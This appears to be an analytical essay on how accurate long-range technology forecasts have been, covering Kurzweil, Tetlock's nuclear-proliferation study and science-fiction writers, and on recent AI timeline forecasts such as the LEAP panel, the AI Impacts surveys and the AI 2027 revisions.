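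According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

Weak links could account for the gap. If coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, releases speed up by only 30%. The remaining time might be spent deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. Each release may also contain more than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. The downloads suggest that demand is another limit, since people have only so much use for new software.

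### How much warning would the tests give?

The strongest objection to this evidence is that economic statistics would show an explosion only once it was well under way. That is true of productivity growth, because it is the acceleration itself. A rise from 2% to 3% could take several years to distinguish from ordinary variation, but a jump to 10% would be obvious within months, since the first quarterly estimates appear about five weeks after the quarter ends.

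Capital's share gives decades of warning in Nordhaus's simulation, but only because he set $\sigma$ at 1.25. If AI were a much closer substitute for workers, with a $\sigma$ of 5, capital's share would rise from 40% to 80% once effective capital per worker had grown about ninefold, instead of nearly 8,000-fold. That would take a little over three years if effective capital doubled every year. It would probably take longer, because most capital is buildings and ordinary machines, which nobody can double in a year.

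| Measure | What would point to a break | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Customers' spending catches up with it | Several years, with a high risk of false alarms |
| Programmers' output | Releases and downloads rise as fast as code | A few years, but for one industry |
| Real interest rates | A rise of several points that inflation and borrowing can't explain | Up to the length of the bond, if investors are right |
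| Capital's share along supply chains | Some industries approach 100% | Years before a production loop gets going |
| Capital's share of all income | A rise of more than one point a year | A few years to several decades |
| Productivity growth | More than 4% a year for several years | None |

The current readings therefore make explosive growth unlikely in the next two or three years, but they are weak evidence about the 2040s, especially if growth jumps as suddenly as Hanson expects.

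## How accurate were forecasts made twenty or more years ahead?

Most long lists of technology forecasts made twenty or more years ahead have turned out less than half right. Forecasts about computing and communication have done much better than the rest, and specialists have foreseen some slow political changes 25 years in advance. But the scores depend heavily on how strictly judges grade. Published scores for Ray Kurzweil's forecasts range from 7% to 86%.

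### Lists of coming inventions

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel of technically literate judges grade the list, and they decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communication had. Albright thought these two fields did better because they followed steady trends that were already visible in the 1960s. If every item was very likely, roughly 80% of the whole list should have arrived on time, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident about the other fields.

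Every five years, Japan's government asks experts in all fields of science and technology what will happen over the next 30 years. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how many of the developments forecast in the first five surveys, from 1970 to 1991, had happened about twenty years later. In the first survey, 28% had fully happened, 36% had partly happened and 36% had not, compared with 10%, 58% and 32% in the fifth. Accuracy therefore fell by almost two-thirds if only full successes count, but rose slightly, from 64% to 68%, if partial ones count too.

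Results are more encouraging for military technology. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts assess forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead and found them highly accurate. One possible reason is that armed forces plan and pay for equipment decades ahead, so some forecasters may have been describing projects that had already begun.

Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) found that technology forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better than numerical methods at predicting whether something would happen, but worse at predicting when.

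*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for ten years ahead, 11 to 20 years ahead and more than 20 years ahead. All three groups beat an uninformed guess. This result may differ from the previous finding because of how much error each grader allowed. An error of five years is large for a ten-year forecast but small for a thirty-year one. Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to expect things too late as too early, and could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

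### Kurzweil, from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil is unusual among futurists because he put dates on hundreds of predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His accuracy figure of 86% combines the first two groups.

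Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, thought someone other than Ray Kurzweil should grade Kurzweil's predictions. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated them much more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages. The programmer Dan Luu later graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, mostly for 2019 or earlier, and counted as correct only those that were true exactly as written.

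| Judge | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct | 2% |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59, various dates | 7% | 93% |

Only some of these forecasts looked twenty years ahead; those for 2009 were made about ten years earlier. The number of predictions also depends on how the text is divided. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the book and called 102 of them correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil later counted 147, and Armstrong divided the same material into 172. Splitting a long sentence into five predictions gives it five times as much weight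 as counting it once.

### How the grading rule makes the difference

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. He counts this as correct because a few companies were making such displays and he never said they would be common. Luu counts it as wrong because pilots were already wearing displays on their heads in 1999, so if a few specialised uses are enough, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it. Luu's rule seems better here, because we learn nothing about the future from a forecast that was already true.

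Other disagreements are about whether every part of a prediction must come true. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks this wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. Kurzweil defends a similar prediction, about computers in clothing and jewellery, by citing iPods that people clipped to their shirts and computers inside hearing aids. Under Luu's rule, the more parts a prediction has, the more likely it is to fail. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being true, the whole has only a 34% chance.

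That rule can also hide a forecaster's best predictions. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Luu marks this wrong, again because of the "and". Genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution, never became very important. But neural networks are the basis of nearly all modern AI, which few people in 1999 expected, and someone who had acted on that half of the prediction would have done very well.

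Kurzweil and his critics sometimes disagree about the facts. Kurzweil said three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009, since manufacturers stacked most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 25% of memory chips and 6% of other chips by 2015.

The results also depend on how the votes are averaged. Luu notes that Holden Karnofsky misread the 12% "true" in Armstrong's 2019 results as a share of the predictions, when it is a share of all the volunteers' votes. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction and rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 predictions (3%) came out as true. But this method pulls results towards the middle. If one volunteer in four votes "false" and the rest vote "true", the average is only "weakly true". Similarly, only 32 predictions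 (30%) came out as false, although 52% of the votes were "false". So 3% is no fairer a measure of Kurzweil's accuracy than 12%.

None of this justifies the 86% accuracy that Kurzweil claimed for his predictions for 2009. Both groups of volunteers put it below 50%, and Armstrong, who graded him more generously than any other outside judge, called him an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

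### Was Kurzweil wrong or only early?

Kurzweil's supporters often say that he gets the future right but the dates wrong. Armstrong suggested checking this by grading the 2019 predictions again later. Most of them should be true by 2029 if Kurzweil is ten years early, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Some have since come true. Luu marked as wrong the prediction that computers would be making their own art and music by 2019, but within a few years millions of people were using programs that did both. A four-year error in a twenty-year forecast is a good result by most standards.

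Kurzweil's predictions about software have generally held up better than those about hardware and the body. In 2020 a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that speech recognition and machine translation had arrived only in the previous few years, but that chips made from carbon nanotubes, which Kurzweil expected to be standard by 2019, were not close to arriving. His predictions about virtual reality did worst. The volunteers agreed unanimously on just five of the 105 predictions, and all five were false predictions about things like touch suits and three-dimensional phone calls.

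Grading forecasts again later is a generous test, though, because most inventions stay invented, so nearly any list of new technologies will look more accurate with time. A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil expected most lessons in 2019 to take place through computers, often with the teacher somewhere else, and the pandemic moved many lessons online for a while in 2020.

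In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so that a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu found that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide at the time, and that the rise wasn't speeding up. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the turning point in 2029, 18 years later than the 2011 date implied by his first forecast.

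The error matters because Kurzweil used the same reasoning for computers, where it worked much better. He has always regarded his charts of computing power as his most important predictions, and says computing power has continued to follow them. The charts forecast how much computing people will be able to buy, but not what they will do with it or whether biology will follow the same curve.

### Three writers of science fiction

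Karnofsky, who then co-ran Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people who think hard about the distant future are good at predicting it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, so his choice didn't depend on whether their forecasts were right. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to find and grade the predictions in about a third of their non-fiction. Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead.

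Karnofsky counted Asimov and Clarke as right about half the time and Heinlein as right about 35% of the time. He considered Asimov's results impressive because many of the predictions were detailed and far from obvious. Heinlein's were much weaker, and some of his successes were predictions that nobody would invent something impossible, such as time travel. He also predicted that medicine would conquer the common cold and, elsewhere, that people would probably still be looking for a cure, so one of the two had to be right. Leech (2022) wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three were not great "but weren't terrible either".

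Luu thinks this is far too kind, for several reasons:

- **Near misses.** Arb Research had a middle category for predictions that were ambiguous or nearly right, and Karnofsky left it out of his percentages. With 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, that gives 50%, while counting near misses as misses gives 40%.
- **Statements that can't fail.** The graders gave full marks to a prediction that something "may well" happen, and to a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport.
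- **Trends already under way.** They also gave full marks to a prediction that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent.

Luu is right that the percentages are too high, because a statement that something "may well" happen can't be wrong, and counting it as a prediction raises the score. But Luu also accepts that the three writers score significantly better than Kurzweil and the other futurists even when near misses count as misses. That comparison is rough too, because Luu graded the futurists more strictly than Arb Research graded the writers.

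Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what follows from the record. Karnofsky argues that the writers were guessing casually, so people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast and state probabilities should do better. Luu replies that stating a probability helps only if it comes from understanding the subject. A detailed model whose answer depends mostly on one guessed number is no more reliable than the guess. This is a fair warning about elaborate models, but it doesn't show that careful work is useless, and Luu's own best forecasters had studied their subjects closely.

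### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

The best-designed study of long-range forecasting is about politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is known for showing how often political experts fail to beat simple rules. In 1988 and 1997, he asked some of these experts to estimate the probabilities of political outcomes 25 years ahead, and the last forecasts could be checked in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

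The forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would move or regions break away. Tetlock picked slow-moving events that had a realistic chance of happening within 25 years, but no more than about one in four. He left out easy questions, such as whether Iceland would get nuclear weapons, and ones that were impossible to forecast, such as who would be the American president in 25 years.

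*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). Suppose you randomly pick one forecast about a country that acquired nuclear weapons and another about a country that didn't. The AUC is the chance that the first forecast gave the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and always giving higher probabilities to the countries that acquired the weapons scores 1.

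The curve shows the share of real cases caught at each rate of false alarms. For example, a government that acted whenever a nuclear specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the real cases and raised a false alarm in 4% of the others. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms. A good forecaster catches more real cases than a poor one at the same rate of false alarms.

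| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear weapons specialists' forecasts lost almost no accuracy over 25 years. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all became declared nuclear powers, a 71% to 75% chance of doing so. They gave Iraq 37% and Taiwan 1%. The generalists, who were highly educated but worked on other subjects, gave India, Pakistan and North Korea 51% to 54% and Iraq 49%, so they barely distinguished Iraq from the countries that became nuclear powers. Both groups gave Iran about a 50% chance.

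Tetlock and colleagues found no significant difference between specialists and generalists in forecasting border changes. As forecasts extended further into the future, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. The likely reason is that building a bomb has a few clear requirements (the technology, the money and a strong enough motive), and specialists know which governments meet them all. Borders move for many different reasons, and an expert on one dispute may know little about the next.

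The study was small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and two of them are counted twice because they were included in both years. AUC also depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size, so a forecaster who gave 2% to every country that became a declared nuclear power and 1% to every other country would score a perfect 1. On a measure that does include size, the specialists still beat a rule based on how often such events actually turned out to happen.

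The result for nuclear war is less reassuring. In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. The specialists scored better because nobody did, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the best forecasters will look bad after a sudden catastrophe if they took it less seriously than other people did. The same would be true of explosive economic growth. People who have done well by expecting the usual will look best until the year it happens, so their record is weak evidence about whether it will.

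### Which kinds of forecast did best?

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations, 1967 | Up to 33 | Technically literate panel | Under half right and on time, but about 80% in computing and communication |
| Japanese surveys, 1970–91 | About 20 | Later government surveys | 10–28% fully happened, or 64–84% counting partial successes |
| Military technology | 20–30 | Experts | High accuracy |
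| Kurzweil for 2019 | 20 | 34 volunteers | 24% true or weakly true |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Mostly 30 or more | Arb Research | About half, half and 35% |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | Historical record | AUC of 0.97 for specialists |
| Borders | 25 | Historical record | AUC of about 0.75 |

Forecasters have done best when they extended a trend that had been measured for years and whose causes they understood. Even then, they have often been wrong about how people would respond. For example, the futurist Patrick Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper after 1998. He concluded, according to Luu, that homes would have a great many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

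Extending a trend without knowing its causes has worked badly. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) pointed to an economy that doubled every 15 years and strongly implied that this would continue for at least another 70 years. World output had just doubled in about 15 years, but the next two doublings took about 20 years each. According to Luu, Toffler often chose trends that were about to stop.

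Pessimists have done no better than optimists. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Like Kurzweil, he made the mistake of applying one big idea to everything and moving the date when the prediction failed.

Luu found that people with deep knowledge of one field did much better than general futurists. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon, got about half of nine predictions right, compared with 10% for Dixon and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. Luu was also impressed by Microsoft memos from the 1990s that foresaw the importance of the web browser. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory after every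 futurist on the original list had done badly. Tetlock's specialists are better evidence because he picked them before anyone knew the outcomes. Their expertise helped in some subjects and made no difference in others.

### Why the record teaches so little

Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the subject for Open Philanthropy, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that we can learn very little from past forecasts about whether or how well people can foresee the distant future. This is because hardly any old forecasts are in a form that anyone can score properly.

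Most forecasts made twenty or more years ahead are too vague to score. Luu gave up on scoring John Naisbitt, who wrote the best-seller *Megatrends*, because his predictions were more like horoscopes. Vague predictions look accurate afterwards because something nearly always fits them. Scoring only the precise forecasts could also mislead, because they may be unusually bold or unusually safe.

Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities. Kurzweil predicted that the world economy would keep growing until 2019 as flatly as he predicted that household robots would be everywhere. He can hardly have been equally sure of both, but without probabilities nobody can check his calibration. A 7% success rate would be excellent for someone who had given each event a 7% chance, but terrible for someone who had called them near certainties. Stating probabilities also discourages the common trick of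 making many predictions and advertising only the successes. For example, a futurist who gets 4% of 500 predictions right can still advertise 20 successes.

The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline, such as a simple rule or an ordinary person's guess, to compare with the forecasts. Armstrong thought getting even 30% right was far better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, but admitted that there was no decent way to work out what chance would be. IEEE Spectrum points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers through a national network called Minitel. Kurzweil's often-praised prediction that portable computers would connect everyone to libraries and information services around the world came three years later, in 1990. Luu found that the use of cochlear implants, which Kurzweil correctly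 expected to be widespread by 2019, had kept growing at its old slow pace, so extending the existing trend would have given the same correct forecast.

Tetlock's study avoids all three problems by using precise questions, stated probabilities and simple rules for comparison, but it covers only two subjects. Tetlock and colleagues have suggested a follow-up from 2024 to 2049. Its 25-year results would arrive too late to help anyone decide how far to trust today's forecasts of the 2040s.

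## How have forecasts of AI turned out, and what do they say about 2035 to 2060?

Over the past few years, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. It solved hard problems sooner than they expected, and AI companies earned more. Forecasters have been right that AI would not yet change the wider economy much. But nearly all of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead, and forecasters who did equally well disagree widely about when AI will be able to do most human work.

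### Who was too slow?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

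Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, has run since June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Todd is on the panel, so he was partly assessing his own forecasts.

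The table combines Todd's scores with results from two of the institute's reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. Annualised revenue is a company's current sales rate scaled to a full year.

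| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts 75% and public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
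| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | Most forecasters 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters expected nothing large by now | Nothing large |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out. OpenAI's model reached 33% by solving five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them. The FrontierMath result is much stronger evidence, because AI passed the experts' 2030 figure more than three years early and by a wide margin.

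Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% a year before that. He gives two reasons why his forecast was too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misjudged how test scores rise. While scores are still low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

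Some forecasts of AI's test scores were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

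Progress in AI surprised forecasters in an older tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what AI went on to achieve on four measures, and experts gave 24.6%. For one of the four, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

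The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't underestimate new technology in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

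Company leaders' good score deserves some suspicion, because someone who always predicts very fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five bold public forecasts by September and found that four had missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Even at Anthropic, the company's own models were writing 80% of its new code by May 2026, still short of the forecast. Five forecasts chosen for being bold are a poor sample, but the misses fit Todd's rule that leaders are right about the direction of progress but expect it too early.

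The forecasts about GDP and employment were right, but they were the easiest to make, because they predicted only that the economy would carry on as before. They would have been right in almost any two-year period since the Second World War. They are therefore some evidence of slow adoption in the 2020s but little help in predicting the 2040s.

### The mathematics surprise

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. In 2026, AI solved two, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, only one of which people had solved.

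The researchers' forecast for such a problem had been moving in the wrong direction. In the 2023 round of the survey, they put it 27 years away, at about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later they put it about four years further off. Over the same year they moved up by five years their date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

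Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median dates for high-level machine intelligence from all four rounds:

| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. A machine that does every task better than people in 2042 should be a better mathematician than any person, yet the researchers expected to wait another 12 years for a famous proof. When researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median date for automating all of them was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. The survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, and until someone explains it, neither date deserves much trust.

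The sample has problems too. Only 10% of the researchers replied, leaving 1,580 usable answers. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its list of researchers from conferences where those companies now publish less.

LEAP's experts did better on mathematics but were still surprised. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. They gave that forecast between mid-August and mid-September 2025, about a year before OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 6% in the first year. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them putting the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%.

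Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

The 30-year forecast was 28 years too late, which is as bad as anything in Kurzweil's record, though his errors were in predicting things too early. It shows that AI researchers as a group could not foresee a major advance in their own field two years ahead. The other dates in the survey are not necessarily too late by the same amount, because in mathematics AI has the advantage of practising on proofs that computers can check.

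### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more detailed forecasts than most groups, and has revised them in public. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The forecasters chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for this to happen. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later.

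| Published | Main forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI in 2027, as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | Automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researchers in 2027 |

The precise dates in the December revision come from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which attributes the delay partly to how the new model handles shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gives his own date as "around 2030".

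By August 2026 the group had improved its model and felt "somewhat more confident", as it wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's study of Anthropic came out less than three months later, and it implies that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

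They now think superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will exist before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways, and most gave 2027. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Running their full model and keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

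That agreement is weaker than it seems, because most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic. The last method also discards more than 96% of the model's histories and relies on the few that remain, even though the model has just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues investigated the failure but could not reach a firm conclusion about its cause.

The revisions were less dramatic than they looked in the headlines. The dates 2027, 2034 and 2027 belong to different milestones, and the first was a most likely year rather than a median. Individual members' forecasts moved less. Eli Lifland's median for superhuman AI researchers went from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo had already given them a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even these smaller revisions matter for the period after 2035, because they change how much of the transition would still lie ahead.

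### Good updating or little knowledge?

A forecaster who learns something surprising ought to change the forecast, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that in October a forecaster gave the old model a 90% chance of being right. The other 10% went to a rival in which a speed-up this large had a 50% chance. The old model gave the speed-up 4%. By Bayes' rule, seeing it raises the probability of the rival to

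$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.04} \approx 58\%$$

So one surprising result can make a careful person abandon a model they had trusted.

The calculation assumes that METR's number is right, but METR itself would not be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If measurement errors gave METR a 20% chance of reporting such a large figure even when the old model was right, the probability of the rival would rise only to 22%. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how likely such errors are. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

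Another test, which doesn't depend on METR, is whether forecasters could have predicted the direction of their own revisions. Good forecasters can't, because anyone who expects to name an earlier date next month has a reason to name it today. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier, so they at least roughly pass. The AI Impacts surveys do worse, because their date moved earlier every time. That could be chance, but we would also see it if researchers kept giving new evidence too little weight.

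*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* finds that forecasters often change their dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people) in the same direction at around the same time. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier. In 2025 everyone who changed their dates, except Todd, moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier. They may have been responding to the same news or to one another.

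Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so he suggests that METR's findings should not have surprised people. He agrees that earlier dates are right but puts the chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worries that some people now treat the fastest case as the normal one.

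Some people have long suspected that experts always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether recent survey dates reflect evidence or this habit. The habit can't explain the whole change. If researchers always said 20 years, their date would move a year later every year, but it moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Their latest answer was 18 years, however, which is back within the 15-to-25-year range.

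The November revision probably shows both good updating and little knowledge, since people who know little should change their forecasts a lot when evidence arrives. The AI Futures Project's mistake was being overconfident in August, when its range of likely outcomes was too narrow to include what METR reported in November. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* had earlier reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had brought their dates forward and none was especially reliable.

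### What forecasters expect now

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he or Kokotajlo is right, the transition will be largely over by 2035. Neither gives a figure for economic growth in the decades that follow.

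Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. That is still much sooner than he expected in 2023, when he and Besiroglu gave even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. The forecasts aren't about exactly the same event, but the difference is too large to come only from the wording.

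Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, separates what AI can do from what people use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives AI a 25% chance of being capable of 90% of office and other knowledge jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He then expects a delay before AI does even half of that work, with a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten years. Adding ten years to 2034 suggests that AI will be doing half of that work by roughly 2044. So AI could reach that level of capability before 2035 and still cause most of its economic change afterwards.

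LEAP's latest forecasts put AGI later. In spring 2026 its experts gave a median date of 2050, and the superforecasters gave 2047. These dates are easy to misread without the panel's definition of AGI, which is a system on the market that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

But those dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. If it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That makes AGI more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' 2047 happens to match Roodman's date for an economic explosion, but he got his by fitting a curve to past output, so neither date supports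 the other.

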